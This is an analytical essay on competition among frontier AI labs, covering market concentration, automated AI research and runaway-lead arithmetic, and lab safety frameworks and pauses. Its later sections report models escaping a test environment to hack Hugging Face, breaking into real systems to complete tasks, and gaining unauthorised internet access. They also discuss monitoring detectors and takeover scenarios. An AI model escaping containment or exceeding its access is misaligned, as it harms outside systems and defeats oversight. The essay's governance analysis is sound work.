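Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft of their paper in September 2023, when GPT-4 had a clear lead over every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4. The top two models were then so close that, by the rating system's formula, users would prefer the higher-rated one only 55% of the time.

The lead has since changed hands repeatedly. On Epoch AI's capability index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, ahead of OpenAI's best model. OpenAI retook the lead in December with GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), Google in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6), and OpenAI again in March with GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7). The uncertainty in each score is larger than any of these gains, so some of the lead changes may not be real. No developer pulled far ahead, and by late November Anthropic and OpenAI were tied.

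Open-weight models remain behind, by an amount that depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists these measurements:

| Date | Test | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

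The later figures come from narrower tests, so the table doesn't prove that the gap has doubled. A lag in months can also make a large difference in ability look small. The four-month gap in May corresponded to eight points on the index, or nearly seven months of progress at the average rate since late 2024. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

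Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, calls their position "perpetual catch-up". If the lag stayed at a few months, open models would not overtake the leaders, but a leader would also struggle to charge monopoly prices for long. These comparisons leave out unreleased models.

### Measuring concentration

Antitrust authorities measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It adds up the squares of the companies' market shares:

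HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²,

where each share *s* is a percentage. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, here about 2.2. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

The index measures how unequal the shares are at one moment, not which firms hold them. If the firms with 60% and 30% swapped shares every year, the HHI would stay at 4,600. A market can therefore be highly concentrated and still have no permanent leader.

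Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the HHI for the use of frontier models at only 1,149, and argues that people who worry about concentration are looking at the wrong part of the industry. But that figure comes from OpenRouter alone, where Chinese developers' models account for about 66% of use. As Epoch AI notes, most people who use Claude probably don't reach it through OpenRouter. Other market shares lead to quite different results:

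| What the shares measure | Date | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on generative AI | End of 2023 | OpenAI, 39% | at least 2,470 |
| The same, with Microsoft counted as part of OpenAI | End of 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft, 69% | at least 4,810 |
| Use through OpenRouter | July 2026 | one provider, 19% | about 1,150 |
| Businesses' direct spending on language models | 2026 | Anthropic, 55% | at least 3,025 |

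The minimums are calculated from the published shares and leave out the smaller firms. The 2023 shares come from Korinek and Vipra, with Google at 7%. Counting Microsoft with OpenAI makes sense because Microsoft's AI products ran on OpenAI's models. The figure for businesses is the square of Anthropic's share alone. That share comes from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, and may be too high, so the true index could be lower.

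The rows measure different markets, so we cannot tell from them whether concentration has risen or fallen since 2023. They suggest that the market is highly concentrated wherever customers spend the most, and that its leader has changed. At the end of 2023, Anthropic was too small to have its own entry in Korinek and Vipra's chart.

### One winner, a small group, or the suppliers

None of this rules out a single winner. Internet platforms also competed fiercely for years before single firms came to dominate their markets, and some weaker AI companies have already stopped competing. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing helped cause those deals. For one firm to win outright, though, something would have to stop the others from copying it.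 The most likely candidate is AI that speeds up its own developer's research.

A group of two or three leaders fits the record better than a single winner. Training costs keep small firms out, while copying and falling prices keep the big ones close together. The order within the group can change quickly, even as joining it becomes harder. Customers would still have a choice, but perhaps not much bargaining power, since a few firms can learn to avoid price wars without agreeing to. Parekh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same list price for their top models. Identical prices could mean that the two compete hard or that neither wants to start a price war, so they are weak evidence for either.

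#### Power further up the supply chain

The labs' suppliers may be in a stronger position than any lab. In Akimitsu's figures, cloud computing has a fairly modest HHI of 1,410, but high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, scores 8,100 because the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that market scores 10,000. One firm also sells about 86% of AI processors, and that share alone implies an HHI of about 7,400.

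A company or country with a monopoly on an input can hurt buyers by raising the price or cutting off supply. A small price increase raises the final product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. AI chips make up a large part of a lab's costs, so their price matters. The metal gallium makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost. If its share were 0.1%, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.1%, but a factory that needs gallium and cannot get any would be unable to make chips. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and it banned exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu points out that antitrust law is of little use against these bottlenecks because most are in other countries or controlled by states.

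Suppliers usually earn more when several labs bid for their products, so a powerful supplier may want to keep several labs in business. That incentive changes when the supplier also sells its own models. In 2024, when Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was starting to build competing models, Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use that position to "strangle" OpenAI. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now buy computing power from several companies. This gives each supplier less power over them, but it offers little protection against a failure at TSMC or ASML, on which nearly all of those companies depend.

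## Could automated AI research make a short lead permanent?

Copying has kept the leading labs within months of each other. That could change if a leader's models did the research for its next models, because being ahead would then make the leader improve faster. A rival might then fall further behind even if it copied everything it could see.

### How the feedback would work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides model building into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting results. A model that helps with both lets the staff test more ideas each month. Some of those ideas get more capability out of the same chips, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up work on the one after that. In the extreme case, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system designs and trains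 its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it was "not there yet" and that this outcome was not inevitable.

In a race for sales, a company that loses one round can cut its prices, wait for a better model and win its customers back. If AI systems greatly sped up AI research, that would be harder, because the loser would start the next round with slower research as well as fewer customers. The winner might also sell less so that it could use more of its chips for experiments. The labs would then compete more for control of the most powerful systems than for revenue, and each would have more reason to fear a pause. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead."

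In early 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch predicted that Anthropic would have the best AI at the end of the year, because it seemed furthest along in automating its research. *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* made this prediction even though it ranked Anthropic last of five labs on both data and compute. By late November, Anthropic's best public model was level with OpenAI's.

### The arithmetic of a three-month lead

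Suppose that AI does all the research and that a lab's capability, *C*, grows at a rate equal to its own square. A lab that is twice as capable then improves four times as fast:

d*C*/d*t* = *C*², which gives *C* = 1/(*T* − *t*).

*t* is time in months, and *T* is the month in which the formula reaches infinity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before *T*. In this example, *T* is 12 for the leader and 15 for the follower, so the follower is exactly where the leader was three months earlier.

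| Month | Leader's capability divided by follower's | The same ratio under exponential growth | The same ratio if the follower can copy the leader after one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 9 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 11 | 4 | 1.25 | 2 |

At month 11 the leader is four times as capable as the follower, though it is still only three months ahead. The ratio at month *t* is 1 + 3/(12 − *t*), which rises without limit as *t* approaches 12.

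Under ordinary exponential growth, capability grows in proportion to its current level, not to the square of that level, so a three-month lead always means the same ratio between the leader's capability and its rival's.

Leaks and imitation shrink the gap. If stolen files, departing staff, published papers or distillation let the follower reproduce whatever the leader had a month earlier, the 3 in the formula becomes a 1, and the leader is twice as capable at month 11 instead of four times as capable. The ratio still grows unless copying is instant.

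The square is also a generous assumption, since it leaves out that good ideas tend to get harder to find. If each improvement takes more work than the last, the power in the equation falls below 2. At a power of 1, growth is only exponential, and below 1 the follower catches up in relative terms. Since capability has no natural unit, we also can't infer from "four times as capable" what the leader could do to the follower.

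### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, chat messages and other documents. Claude analyzed how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's role on a six-level scale.

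At the second-highest level, "leading," a person sets a broad goal and supervises while Claude does most of the work. In February, less than 1% of the work was at that level or above. In August, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached the top level, full autonomy.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

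Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a small training program. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. In an open-ended safety project that month, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, after two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

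OpenAI announced in early September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios. 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* that OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that deciding what to work on remains the weakest point. Tasks longer than four hours still need frequent human help.

The companies took all of these measurements themselves, and Anthropic used its own model to do the grading. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the June figures were unaudited and came days after Anthropic filed to go public. People also tend to overrate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff, who know the earlier studies of this bias, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

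#### An outside look

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models have probably been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times.

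Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. So Anthropic, at least, thinks rivals could quickly use its methods.

The company's public estimate was slightly lower. In an August report, it said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version of that report.

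Faster progress alone does not prove that AI is improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and attributed this to reasoning models. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI assistance contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. METR's 80% figure therefore matters more to the argument for a runaway lead than the doubling does, and it is harder to check.

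### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling the work

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not take part in the assessment, works out how much faster the researchers must have become. Capability depends on the compute used for training and on software improvements that get more out of that compute. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth in capability, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate while compute's contribution stayed the same.

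Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling software progress would then take nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times as much when the speed-up begins, and perhaps ten times as much by now, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

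In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that speeding up labour fivefold would be enough to double the pace of progress. It disputes Anthropic's April estimate, which implied that labour would have to speed up about fortyfold. Because these estimates differ so much, it is hard to tell from a reported productivity gain how strong the feedback is.

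The need for experiments weakens this feedback. If AI labour grows in proportion to capability while compute for experiments stays fixed, Cotra's square root changes the *C*² in the equation above to *C*<sup>1.5</sup>, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would still grow, but more slowly.

### The case for a runaway lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead big enough to let a project achieve complete world domination. He argued that whether the first project gets one depends largely on how long the *takeoff* lasts, AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader probably finishes before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.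 A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, estimate how fast software would improve once AI can do all AI research, even if nobody adds chips. The result depends heavily on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. If *r* is above 1, each doubling arrives faster than the one before. Their estimates of *r* run from about 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2, so they cannot rule out that progress would slow down. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. These probabilities rest on many judgement calls, but they show why a lead of a few months worries people who would have thought it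 unimportant in 2023.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, one of the best-known stories about runaway AI, follows a fictional American company whose models speed up its research many times over. Chinese spies steal one of the models, and a Chinese lab stays only a few months behind. The American company never feels safe from this rival, and partly because the gap is so small, it keeps going even after its staff find signs that its newest AI is working against them.

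The scenario's pace no longer looks extreme. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks, based on METR's results, that actual progress is several months ahead of the scenario. He also relays an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. But Todd extrapolates a long way from six months of data. The tasks that AI took over first were probably the easiest to automate, and automating the choice of which problems matter may take much longer.

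### What could hold the leader back

Anthropic says progress could stall if chips or electricity run short, or if more training doesn't produce good research judgement, but it considers a stall unlikely. Human review of AI-written code could also become a bottleneck. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks.

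Rivals also have AI that speeds up their research. If a lab with a three-month lead doubles its pace and its rival doesn't, after a year the gap is worth 15 months of progress at the old pace. If both labs double their pace at the same moment, the gap stays at three months of progress at the old pace, which the rival can now cover in six weeks.

How well a follower does depends heavily on its compute. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the same 18-month takeoff as in the three-lab example, with compute again doubling every six months. The speed of research in this model is the productivity of the lab's best AI multiplied by the square root of its research compute, and that productivity rises tenfold during the takeoff. Gan leaves rivals out, but the same equation can describe one that begins its takeoff six months late, spends the same share of its compute on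 research and copies nothing:

| Rival's compute compared with the leader's | Rival's progress through takeoff when the leader finishes | Months by which the rival finishes late |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 52% | 2.4 |
| Half | 29% | 6 |
| A quarter | 19% | 10 |
| A tenth | 11% | 16 |

A rival with equal compute makes up more than half of its delay because it has more chips at each stage than the leader had at that stage, but it is only about halfway through when the leader finishes. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have compute commitments of similar size, are close to the first row. Many Chinese developers, with roughly a tenth of the leading labs' compute, are closer to the last. By this arithmetic, a large rival would finish only about two months after the leader, while smaller developers would be far behind.

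A two-month lead would not by itself give a developer power over everyone else. That would also take factories, weapons or the cooperation of officials, and most of those take longer to obtain than better software. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and did not use it to take over the world. Governments can also step in. According to Goldstein, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models.

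A lead measured in months can understate how long a rival would need to catch up. Gan also reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, presumably because the rival has less compute and would make the same progress more slowly.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

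Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected partners. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models", with the clearest gains in multi-step simulated attacks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some testers had found the two models about equal, partly because they had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

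The lead in finding flaws was much less clear. Companies that used Mythos Preview reported finding far more flaws, but they were also spending far more on the search. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

No rival had matched Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws when Epoch AI published its comparison on June 11. On September 3, five months after Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios credits with major gains in cybersecurity. Axios does not compare the two models, so a catch-up time of five months is only plausible. Models on the trend line would have reached Mythos Preview's level in early November, and OpenAI would have reached it in early August if it had stayed three months ahead of the line. A lead of roughly four to seven months therefore seems likely.

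Anthropic could use the model for its own research during that time. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four, though Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower. If a lead of this size compounded, Anthropic should have moved further ahead. But its next model of the same class, Mythos 5, came out in June and was only modestly better at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview. By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch AI's general index.

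This is evidence against a runaway lead in 2026, but AI was still doing little to speed up AI research when the test began. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work in February. If a developer gains a similar lead in 2027, AI could already be doing most of that work.

How long a lead lasts also depends on its source. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warned that a single model ahead of trend might be a fluke. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thinks most of the jump came from Anthropic's renewed ability to train a larger model. A rival with enough chips can also train a larger model, but it would struggle to copy a lead that came from better automated researchers it had never seen.

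## Has competition weakened safety practice?

A lab that fears losing a lead of a few months can save time by testing less. Strong evidence that competition has this effect would be a case in which a developer dropped or shortened a safeguard, cited a rival as the reason, and no other explanation fit better. Few cases meet all three conditions. Companies seldom admit to weakening safeguards, so the lack of an admission proves little, and a company that does blame its rivals may be making excuses. Every frontier lab also has competitors, so researchers can't compare these labs with one that has none.

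### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Published safety frameworks are the easiest safeguards to check, because each version has a date and the companies explain their changes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability, and during development for one that reaches "Critical." In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

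Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who warned of a race to the bottom. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, argues that the framework is so vague about how sure OpenAI must be of its safeguards that it "isn't much of a commitment" with or without the clause.

Anthropic had put such a clause in a footnote six months before OpenAI wrote its own, and Google DeepMind had added one in February.

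| Framework | What lets the company relax its rules | What it promises in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk to the world | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other relevant developers do not adopt similar protections | Nothing specific |
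| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | To confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, add no meaningful risk overall and stay more careful than the rival |

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of the three, but the one about added risk is weaker than it looks. Once a reckless rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the total risk, so OpenAI could meet this condition more easily the worse the rival behaves.

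These clauses show that all three companies expected competition to strain their rules. They permit the companies to lower safeguards, but they are not evidence that any had done so.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic went further in 2026. Until then, the company had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). If it could not put those measures in place in time, it would have to pause.

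Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, split that promise into what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the second part alone. The company called this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

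An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, Firstpost reports.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons for dropping the safeguard besides competition and politics. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026, for example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Second, some of the safeguards that stronger models would need might be impossible for one company to put in place. The research organisation RAND says its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers,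 is "currently not possible" to meet.

Both problems are real, but neither fully explains the change, because a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, or cannot yet protect it, could keep its promise by waiting. Waiting is impractical mainly because rivals would not wait too. That makes this the best-documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, though Anthropic acted in advance. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which careless rivals overtake Anthropic while it pauses, "has not yet arisen".

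Anthropic also made its old policy sound stricter than it was. It said the earlier promise applied regardless of what other developers did, although the October 2024 footnote had allowed lower safeguards if a rival was reckless.

#### What replaced it

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Anthropic's working definition is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

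- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

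Both commitments would be hard to trigger. Rivals keep their best models private for months, so there will rarely be clear evidence that nobody else is close. The second commitment requires strong evidence about every competitor, so one secretive lab would be enough to release Anthropic from it.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by labs worthless. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, credits the company in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* with being honest about its limits but worries that rivals could use the change as an excuse. The honesty has some value, because outsiders are better off knowing beforehand that a company would abandon a promise under pressure than taking false comfort from it.

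In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, which any company can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps the commitments about competitors.

### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside testers had days to do work that had once taken months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model released that April, had less than a week. METR also examined o3 and said it had done so in a relatively short time.

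The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's revised framework, which appeared within days, relies on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews.

This case only partly meets the standard. The tests got shorter, but the people who blamed competition were anonymous, and OpenAI had another explanation. Better tools can save time, and a small upgrade needs less testing than a new generation of models. But automation does little to address the tester's point about GPT-4 if some dangers emerge only after people have worked with a model for weeks.

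Developers usually publish a report on a model's tests and risks, called a system card or model card, when they release it. In 2025 three of them did not:

| Model | Released | Safety report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25 | mid-April | The first release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14 | none | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9 | August 20 | An adviser said that xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

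That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at an international summit in Seoul, and Google answered that it was meeting its commitments. None of the three companies attributed its delay to a rival. Hurry is a plausible explanation for all three delays, but so are small safety teams and indifference. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI over Grok 4, which is one way competitors can push each other towards more care.

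The law now limits this. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish such a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI.

Companies also loosen rules without mentioning competition. After finding in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this and that the main danger lay elsewhere. Both explanations are reasonable, but a company in a hurry might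 also find them convenient, and outsiders can't tell how much haste influenced either decision.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that there is limited evidence of how well such voluntary measures work. Without better evidence of how much danger a safeguard prevents, researchers cannot say how much harm weakening it would do.

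### When the labs held back

Anthropic gave up sales of its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, when it limited access to selected partners because of the model's skill at hacking. But its own researchers kept using it. Limiting a release protects the public from misuse without necessarily slowing the race. It may even free up chips for research, so a developer sacrifices less by limiting a release than by pausing training.

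OpenAI made that sacrifice in August. The month before, some of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The lapse was serious, but Pachocki attributed it to a misjudgement rather than to pressure from a rival.

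On August 7, OpenAI also concluded that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical level, and that the company had never before paused development over safety.

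Four days before this announcement, Anthropic had published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards described there. OpenAI slowed down even though its closest rival had publicly declined to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, arguing that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. If Freedman is right, competition for talent was pushing OpenAI towards caution.

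Anthropic soon paused some AI training too. Its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, because a contractor's test environment had mistakenly given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, contrast the pause with the company's statement two weeks earlier. Anthropic's own problems are enough to explain the decision, though Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, presents it as following OpenAI's lead.

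OpenAI's initial restraint was brief. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical, the first OpenAI had rated so highly, and set out stronger safeguards. The company released the model two days later.

OpenAI stopped again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During that pause it also held back an upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent at finishing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the risk of unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

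On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks (Associated Press, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). A six-week delay would be three times as long as OpenAI's August pause. Anthropic also stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

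Siegler lists several less flattering explanations for this that cynics offered in August, such as a wish to shut out smaller competitors, cut spending before selling shares, or hide a shortage of chips. Some may be partly true, but the labs had real accidents to respond to. OpenAI also embarrassed itself by describing them, which it could have avoided if it only wanted to save money.

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused, although Anthropic had dropped its promise to do so and OpenAI had kept a version of its own. The wording of the frameworks was a poor guide to what the companies did, and accidents were more informative, since most of the pauses came after a model had already done something it should not have.

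When OpenAI rated Astra in September, it was still applying its existing Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, while rewriting it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By mid-November, the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. These rules add to the earlier ones and are stricter, at least on paper.

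### Did the pauses cost OpenAI ground?

The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total. If all of OpenAI's progress had stopped for that time, the company would have lost a bit more than a quarter of a three-month lead. The pauses themselves set it back less than that, because the August one covered only some training and other research continued. The hold on its largest run may have set the company back more, but OpenAI has not said how much.

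Investigating the Hugging Face attack was a minor expense. Experts told Forlini that the computing power probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is at most 0.15% of what OpenAI earns in a quarter. The new monitoring is a more lasting burden. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. This adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work they watch, so monitoring takes up a sixth of the new total (0.2 ÷ 1.2), rather than "a fifth of the machine", as Constantin puts it. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could do about 17% less of that work.

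OpenAI was still level with Anthropic in public rankings in late November, so the rankings show no loss from the pauses. OpenAI's revenue did stall that autumn, and holding back GPT-6.1 might have reduced its sales, but the poor reception of GPT-6.2 could also explain the stall. Anthropic had also slowed some of its training, so comparing the two companies doesn't show how a lab that paused fared against one that didn't. The evidence is consistent with either a small commercial loss from the pauses or none.

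Either way, there was nothing like the collapse that a lab might fear from stopping for a few weeks. But that isn't enough evidence to conclude that a lab could safely stop for six months.

### Has there been a "race to the top"?

In February 2026 Anthropic reviewed how well its safety policy had encouraged other labs to take more care. It said the policy had led its own staff to build better safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous questions about biological weapons, and that rivals had adopted similar frameworks. It conceded that the policy's thresholds had not created much agreement about the risks and that governments had moved slowly.

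Other developers' classifiers are better evidence that safety practices spread between competitors than their frameworks are. Developers may have adopted frameworks partly because the British government wanted them. Classifiers cost money to build and run, and Anthropic says that some companies now use ones similar to its own. Rules in California, New York and Europe have made parts of the voluntary frameworks compulsory, which someone with a purely cynical view of the frameworks would not have predicted.

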